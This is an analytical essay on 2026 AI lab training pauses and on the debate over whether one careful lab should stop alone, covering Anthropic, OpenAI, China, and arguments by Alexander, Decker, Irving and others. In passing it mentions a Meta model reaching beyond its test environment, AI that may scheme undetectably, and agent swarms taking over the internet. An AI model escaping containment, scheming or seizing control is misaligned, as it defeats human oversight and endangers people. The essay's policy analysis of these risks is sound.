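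These are small amounts compared with what Amodei said was needed. In September he hoped for an extra year or two. Even the wait he wants Congress to require would delay automated AI research by only about two months, and Lifland calls that assumption generous. The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. It prefers to cap the computing power labs may spend on AI research, partly because experts can't yet measure risk well enough to agree on when a model is too dangerous to train.

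If one lab waits, the world gains time only until a rival reaches the same point. Suppose Anthropic would automate AI research on June 1 and its nearest rival on June 8. If Anthropic waits 14 days, until June 15, the rival gets there first and the world gains one week instead of two. If the rival also waits 14 days, the world gains the full two weeks. The 14-day rule is therefore more valuable as an example for rivals to follow than as a delay at one lab.

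Even a short delay may still be useful. Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve security and alignment, and those improvements will apply to the next model whether the delay sets back its capabilities by three days or three months. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much commercial damage.

### OpenAI's statement on the same day

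Later on November 30, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) may become relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called on every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

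OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. If a model gave the correct next words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

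Labs could apply this measure to any language model in the same way, as long as they agreed on the text. But it mainly captures what a model learns in pretraining. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how well they write software or work as agents if one had better post-training. Since post-training accounts for a growing share of progress, a lab could stay within a limit on perplexity while its models became much more dangerous.

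The larger weakness is that the statement doesn't specify a first limit. Constantin notes that it also has no provision for monitoring compliance or penalizing a lab that breaks the rules. The authors suggest only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so nobody could yet catch OpenAI breaking this commitment. Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait is more modest, but it is specific, and the company's embedded evaluators could check whether it is kept.

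OpenAI was already developing its own approach when the statement appeared, within hours of Amodei's essay. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's scores, and in September Altman had urged the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for frontier AI. The company may have timed the announcement to share the attention Amodei's essay was getting, rather than to reply to it. The two companies now agree that labs should have to prove they have adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI's sacrifices for this position have mainly been the pauses after its accidents, while Anthropic has started to make sacrifices in advance.

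### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese labs

In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading labs that had revealed a pause in training. Leaders of Google and SpaceXAI joined the discussion in writing on September 12, and Pichai and Musk signed the accord that month. Mark Zuckerberg signed it for Meta, which had not endorsed Amodei's essay on the first day. Meta had disclosed in August that one of its models had reached beyond its test environment, so it had the same kind of warning as the labs that paused.

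The accord is the firmest commitment that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI share. It covers controls and audits, and a company could adopt all four layers without slowing its model training. Google had separately strengthened its safety framework in April and restricted a specialised hacking model in July, but both steps came before Amodei's essay, so they can't be responses to it.

Any of these companies may also have slowed its training privately, perhaps to avoid worrying investors or encouraging competitors. But a private slowdown can't reassure a rival, and OpenAI's complaint about the cost of its pause suggests that the labs did not trust one another to slow down without announcing it.

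Chinese developers had even less reason to follow. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar change of heart. In October Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This was a real safety measure, but it wasn't a slowdown, since the model was much more capable than its predecessor. The US and Chinese governments have done more to cooperate on safety than the labs have. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

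Amodei thinks this limits how far American labs can slow down. In September he wrote that if they slowed by more than their lead over China, projects linked to the Chinese government would pull ahead. Raschka estimates that Kimi is about three months behind the best public American models, so Anthropic's six-week delay would use up roughly half of that lead if it set the company's progress back by the full six weeks. If the AI Futures Project is right that the delay sets progress back by only two or three days, it uses up very little of the lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips.

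## The arguments for and against one lab stopping alone

All the training delays of 2026 were temporary, but some people who fear that AI could kill everyone want a careful lab to stop building more capable models altogether, even if its rivals continue. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against this in *Against SURA*, a post from the autumn of 2026. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", Alexander's name for the view that stopping alone is the only ethical course, with no plan for what happens if the race goes on. On this view, worried employees should also resign, and a worried country should heavily restrict AI whatever other countries do.

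Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but thinks it probably won't happen. According to *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he reasons that many of the good outcomes will have to come from futures without a global pause, all of which he calls Plan C. He therefore thinks people should work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. In his view, SURA ruins the chances of Plan C and may not even help Plan A.

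### The case against stopping

Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, also argues against SURA. Taken together, his post and Alexander's give a case with four premises:

1. If a careful lab stops, its rivals will continue.
2. Those rivals are less careful.
3. The lab that stops loses its lead, and much of its influence.
4. The lead is worth more later, when the lab can spend it on alignment work.

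If all four are true, a careful lab that stops now makes a catastrophe more likely.

Decker argues that a lab can afford safety precautions if it has some market power and is ahead of at least the trailing companies. Precautions are expensive, whether a lab monitors its models more closely during training or delays a project that looks risky. If the leading labs paused, he argues, the others would catch up and companies would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored Decker's post, though he says his views are independent.

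Plan C also includes a pause, but a late one. As Vitalik Buterin describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), the labs that take alignment seriously first widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the other labs catch up. Alexander and his critics therefore disagree mainly about when a careful lab should stop, and whether it should wait for other labs to stop with it.

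### Would rivals continue?

Most of the evidence from 2026 suggests that rivals would keep training if one lab stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training, and no other leading lab announced a pause in response. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Before Alexander's post, a contributor to the online discussion *AI pause will likely backfire* had already argued that a halt by a single company "differentially advantages the least responsible actors".

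The best reply is that voters and legislators could make the other labs stop, even if those labs weren't persuaded. They would notice if a leading lab gave up its main business because it thought the product might kill people. Mowshowitz thinks that people who quit major labs and raise the alarm obviously help. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers public involvement much less dangerous than do people who fear the public would demand something foolish.

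DuPont's promise to stop making CFCs helped governments agree on a phase-out, but by then scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer and a treaty was in place. An AI lab that stopped today would be warning about a disaster that hasn't happened, and its rivals would dispute the warning.

No frontier lab has tried an open-ended stop. The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence about what would happen, because they were short and everyone expected training to resume. A stop can be worthwhile even if rivals are not certain to follow. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the careful lab stays in the race, 25% if it stops and the others continue, and 10% if its stop leads all of them to stop. Stopping then reduces the danger if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the others will follow. That is a demanding condition, but the threshold depends heavily on how much safer the careful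 lab makes the race.

### Are the rivals less careful?

This premise has some support. CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company's models are obviously better behaved than OpenAI's in ordinary ways, and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

But a small difference between the labs isn't enough to justify continuing. In the example above, the careful lab's presence lowers the risk from 25% to 20%. If it lowered the risk only to 24%, stopping would be better even with only a one-in-fifteen chance that the others would follow. OpenAI has also paused training and tightened its rules, so the gap between its standards and Anthropic's may be smaller than Anthropic's supporters think.

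Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that every competitor in a race can describe itself as the careful one. He compares Plan C with an openly jingoistic post by an American technology entrepreneur. He finds Alexander's version much more thoughtful, but says the basic argument in both is that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first.

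Buterin draws on a distinction from Alexander's own earlier writing. Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one because it works equally well for everyone. Buterin thinks racing to stay ahead is symmetric too. If three labs each believe that they are the most careful and that the most careful lab should lead, all three will race, even though at least two of them are wrong about being the most careful.

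A lab's confidence in its own caution is therefore poor evidence, though one of the three may really be much safer. Outsiders would learn more from something a careless lab would find hard to produce, such as years of critical reports from evaluators inside the company. Anthropic didn't yet have such a record, because its evaluators had only started work in October.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length from Alexander's reply to Buterin, in which Alexander says that racing is his last choice. He would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment most seriously to arrange a pause among themselves, though he accepts that they might not manage it. He rejects pressing the better side to surrender after an attempt at agreement has failed. This answers the charge that he simply wants one side to win.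 But companies that have spent years trying to stay ahead of one another may find it hard to agree on a pause at the last moment.

### How much would the lab lose?

A lab that stops for longer than its lead will usually fall behind, though more slowly if its rivals depend on copying it. The effect on its influence is less certain, because it could keep selling its existing models, which would pay for safety research and keep it in touch with customers. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary argument on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar point about a pause by the United States and China, in which both countries would slow the training of new models but people could still use the current ones.

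This income wouldn't last long. If open-weight models stay only about three months behind the best closed ones, a lab that stops training will soon be trying to sell models no better than those people can download. It would then have much less commercial success, which CA23 lists as extremely useful for influencing policy.

A lab that stopped alone might lose influence over recruits and customers but gain it with legislators. David Sacks had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of seeking rules that favour them, a charge that would be hard to make against a lab that no longer built frontier models. Former insiders could also speak about the danger without a product to protect. Amodei's race to the top depends mostly on recruits and customers, so stopping would replace his theory of influence with a less tested one.

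### Is the lead worth more later?

Alexander and Decker's case depends most on timing. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone in at least the next three years, because there aren't enough robots to run the world without people, so the AI would not survive either. He also doubts that a program could improve itself to world domination in hours, because each new model has needed far more computing power than the last. He compares a stop now to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, which he thinks looks silly in hindsight.

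Later models may also make safety research more productive. Amodei compares aligning the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that is right, a lab learns more from a pause when it has models that resemble the dangerous ones. Those models could also do some of the research. For example, if AI made alignment research three times as fast today and ten times as fast in two years, a month of lead would allow three months' worth of human research now or ten months' worth then.

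Investors, staff and governments may also tolerate a pause for only so long, and a lab that uses up their patience early may be unable to stop when the danger is greater. Part of the time gained could also be lost. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that progress after a pause may partly catch up with the old trend, so that powerful AI arrives later but the most critical period is shorter.

One reply is that there may be very little lead to save. In CA23's account, Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause for alignment research while its lead lasts, and then use its AI for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that would end the danger from other developers. CA23 expects the lead to be under a month by then. This is one critic's forecast, but leads among American labs are already short. Even if AI made research ten times as fast, a lead that short would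 allow less than ten months' worth of work. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even accounting for the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI.

Building a lead also uses up time that everyone needs, which Mowshowitz calls burning timeline. For example, a lab that races for two years might bring dangerous AI forward by six months and end up a month ahead of its rivals. Governments and safety researchers everywhere would then have six months less to prepare. Amodei has admitted that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but how much one lab speeds it up is unknown. If its rivals would have made the same discoveries a few weeks later, racing uses up much less time than in this example.

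A lab may also fail to stop when the time comes. It will have the most to lose by stopping near the end of the race, when the models are most valuable and a rival may be a few weeks behind. At each point, someone can argue that it would be better to stop at the next model. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before it had to honour it, so outsiders have reason to doubt a plan that relies on Anthropic stopping later.

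In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, treats the ability to restrain AI development as one of the main things safety depends on, along with safety research and the ability to evaluate risks. If restraint is an ability, a lab can get better at it by practising. Lifland likes Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly for this reason. A short pause now could therefore make a longer one later more likely to succeed.

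Amodei's fear that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year also casts doubt on Decker's three years. Decker might accept that this could happen, since he expects AI to cause serious damage, which he calls "a big mess, not the end of civilization". But a lab could reasonably pause to prevent damage on that scale, and Decker's argument about extinction wouldn't show that the pause was wrong.

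### Would a pause ever end?

Decker also argues that a pause would be permanent, because nobody can ever prove that an AI isn't scheming. Researchers would need other AI systems to check it, and those systems might be scheming too.

He then weakens this argument with an example borrowed from the philosopher W.V.O. Quine, in which visitors to an island hear people say "gavagai" whenever they see a rabbit. The visitors can't prove that the word means "rabbit", but they can still learn to communicate well enough. Similarly, a lab could end a pause when the evidence for safety was good enough, even if it wasn't conclusive.

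Grace thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares the fear that it might to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters say, people will want to resume. Long delays are possible even for useful technologies, since many countries built few nuclear power stations for decades after accidents. But this is a risk when a whole society stops. If one lab stops, its investors and staff will press it to resume, and other companies will continue offering the technology.

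### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander chose an easy target. The version of SURA that Alexander attacks has no plan for what to do if rivals continue. Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposes one that does:

1. A frontier lab announces that it has stopped capability research. It may stop only its frontier training runs, or also smaller experiments meant to make models more capable.
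2. The lab defines the pause itself, to suit its existing teams and projects. It offers to adapt and strengthen the definition with other companies and countries over time.
3. Staff who worked on capabilities move to alignment and product work instead of losing their jobs.
4. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the lab resumes training.

A short pause would do much less harm if nobody followed. In the earlier example, the risk rose from 20% to 25% if the careful lab stopped alone, but it might rise only to 21% if the lab resumed after two months. The pause would then be worthwhile if the chance of the others following were more than one in eleven, instead of one in three. It would also test the first premise directly by showing whether rivals continue.

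Letting the lab define its own pause saves months of negotiation and avoids some antitrust trouble, but it also makes the pause easier to fake. A lab could announce that it had stopped frontier training when it was waiting for new chips anyway, or exclude its most important experiments from the pause. Rivals would probably want an evaluator to confirm what had stopped before they did anything similar.

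A rival that prefers racing could wait for the pause to end. The limited pause works best on labs that want to stop but are afraid to stop alone, as Demis Hassabis's comments in January suggested Google DeepMind might be. Anthropic's delay in November resembled Irving's proposal in that the company moved staff to safety work. But Anthropic delayed only one pretraining run, and it did not say that resuming would depend on whether others joined.

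### Why a conditional promise may be harder to get

It seems easier to persuade a lab to promise to pause if its rivals do, because the promise requires no sacrifice until they pause. Irving disputes this because keeping the promise would require a company to act on ambiguous evidence about other companies' behaviour and intentions, which companies don't usually do.

Suppose Lab A promises to stop if Labs B and C stop. B then announces a pause but continues small experiments. C says nothing, but it hasn't released a model for four months. A's executives have to decide whether B's pause counts despite the experiments, and whether C has paused or is having technical trouble. Stopping would lose them money, so they are likely to decide that the condition hasn't been met. A pause on the lab's own terms avoids these questions at the start, because the executives choose which projects to stop and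 the staff stop them.

Irving's plan doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a lab that has paused must eventually decide whether anyone has followed. If A can't tell, it may resume too early, but the world has still gained some time and A's staff have done some alignment work. Had A only made a conditional promise, the same doubt would have kept it from ever stopping. Irving argues only that a conditional promise isn't strictly easier to get than a pause by one lab. A company whose leaders would never agree to go first might still sign a conditional promise.

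### Does stopping ruin the fallback plan?

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that Plan C is important, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. A global pause may never happen, so somebody should prepare for a world without one. But Mowshowitz thinks that although the world as a whole needs both plans, each group doesn't have to divide its efforts between them. Some people can campaign for a stop while others work on alignment inside labs.

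He also doubts that SURA does much harm to Plan C. He thinks extreme forms could, but he expects reasonable ones to help even Plan C, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear. A lot depends on who responds. If every safety-minded employee resigned from the most careful lab, it would probably become less careful, but if a few resigned and explained why, the remaining staff might have more power to demand precautions.

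Alexander says SURA makes sense only if some combination of these assumptions is true: alignment is very unlikely to succeed in a race, racing is morally forbidden, racing wastes time, or resignations help bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that the list is incomplete, so SURA could be right even if all of them were false. But he doesn't give a conclusive argument for SURA. He is highly uncertain how hard alignment would be under Plan C, and he thinks the practical differences between Alexander and his opponents are smaller than they look.

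Decker also argues that if critics say no decent person can work at a lab, the companies will conclude that nothing they do will satisfy the critics and will treat warnings about danger as a ploy. Critics therefore have good reason to say what evidence would lead them to support further development. However, a lab that stops voluntarily is less likely to provoke that suspicion than an outside campaign is.

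### The argument about China

Amodei's main objection to a long stop is about rival countries more than rival companies. In November he wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported on December 7 that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against delays by the United States alone. Anthropic had announced a delay of its own a week earlier.

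The objection that stopping would give China the lead applies much less to one company than to a whole country. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of the best Chinese lab and one month ahead of OpenAI. If Anthropic alone stops, OpenAI is still two months ahead of China. The United States gives up its whole lead only if the other American labs stop too. A critic therefore can't fully rely on both this objection and the objection that American rivals would continue. If they continue, most of the national lead survives. China becomes the main problem only if they stop too, and in that case the lab's example has worked.

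Even if other American labs follow, the American lead over China is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei wants for alignment work. He proposes to make up the difference with export controls on chips and, if possible, coordination with China.

The AI Futures Project assumes the same short lead but reaches the opposite conclusion. It thinks many years are needed, so no American lead could be long enough and an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland says the group recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the danger is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a deal. Development should resume only if that fails and China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens. It should then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, while the United States tries to slow China down.

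A pause could be a convincing signal because it is expensive. Decker says companies may see warnings from AI's opponents as a ceasefire request from an enemy at a disadvantage. Chinese officials could take the same view of an American proposal for a joint slowdown if American labs were still racing. They would have less reason to be suspicious if the labs had already stopped.

But a pause also removes some of the pressure on China to agree, since it could use the negotiations to catch up. The AI Futures Project deals with this by keeping the option to resume, much as Irving does for a single lab. The threat to resume gets weaker with time. If the American lead is three months and the talks last a year, the United States could be behind by the time it resumes, unless China had depended heavily on copying American models.

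A single lab's stop would be a much weaker signal than a national one, because it would show that one company believed the danger was real, not that Washington did. Nobody knows how Chinese leaders would respond to either. In Alexander's dialogue, a supporter of a mutual pause worries that China might refuse it, or accept it and secretly cheat. These are better objections than the one his imaginary opponent keeps repeating, that China would race ahead while the United States paused alone.

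Buterin questions the idea that China's labs are the rivals that must be beaten. He has some sympathy for developers of open-weight models in China and elsewhere, because he doesn't want a small group in one country to decide who may use an important technology. His argument is more about power than safety, and it doesn't address the worry that open-weight models can lose their safeguards. But it shows how much Plan C depends on agreement about who should win.

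### The moral argument

The arguments so far have been about consequences. There is also a moral argument, which doesn't depend on any of the four premises, that you shouldn't build something you think may kill everyone, even if somebody else would build it instead. Philosophers call this kind of rule deontological because it judges an action by what the action is and not only by its results. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, but he thinks such work does look evil by that standard, and that anyone who continues it needs a very good reason.

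Alexander replies that he thinks a careful lab shouldn't leave the race to careless ones, and he compares this to war and nuclear weapons. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or ask good people to desert its army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one country to give them up while its enemies kept theirs.

Pace offers different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels, and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a company that worked on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than the staff of the company already building one.

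These examples differ in whether the better side's victory is itself dangerous. A Ukrainian victory would not bring about the disaster Ukraine is fighting to prevent. But if the careful lab wins the race, it has built the technology that everybody feared, and its safeguards may still fail. The lab is more like Ukraine if the chance of failure is tiny, and more like Pace's second militia if it is large. People who disagree about the morality of racing are therefore often disagreeing about how likely the safeguards are to fail.

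Amodei accepts a version of the moral rule. He wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He believes it can, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei's version of the rule also leaves open how large a risk would be too large, and Anthropic would be judging that while making money from continuing.

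Nate Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it can be right to build such a technology because you would do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who takes on that responsibility has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. That duty would hold even if all four premises were true. A lab that says it races only because it can't stop the others should work as hard as it can for a law or treaty that would stop them. Anthropic has called for such a law, but it has also spent heavily on staying ahead.

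### What evidence could settle

| Claim | Evidence that could help settle it | Does it depend on how hard alignment is? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would continue | A limited pause by a leading lab | Only slightly, since clearer danger would make stopping more attractive |
| Rivals are less careful | Comparable reports from evaluators inside each lab | No, but the importance of the difference does |
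| The lab would lose its lead and influence | Its models' ranking, sales and recruitment during a pause | No |
| The lead is worth more later | The size of the lead, and how much AI speeds up alignment research | Yes, heavily |
| A pause would help a deal with China | China's response to an American pause | Only partly, through how long a slowdown has to last |
| Nobody should build what may kill everyone | None, though evidence about the risk affects when the rule applies | Partly |

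If alignment is easy, most competent labs will manage it. Stopping would then delay the benefits of AI for little gain, but it also wouldn't matter much which lab was ahead. CA23 concedes that Anthropic's strategy might be the best if the risk of misalignment is negligible.

Alexander and Decker's case is strongest if alignment is difficult but a careful lab could solve it with a few extra months. Giving up a lead of that length early might then cause a catastrophe that the lab could have prevented. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic looks great to people who think its methods can solve alignment, but that things look grim for everyone if those methods can't.

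If alignment needs many years of work, no lab's lead is long enough to be worth protecting. A careful lab that wins the race would probably fail to align its system too, so it risks less by stopping, even if others are unlikely to follow. Researchers can measure the labs' leads now, and a lab could test its rivals' reaction within months. But researchers may not learn how hard it is to align a superintelligent system until somebody is close to building one.
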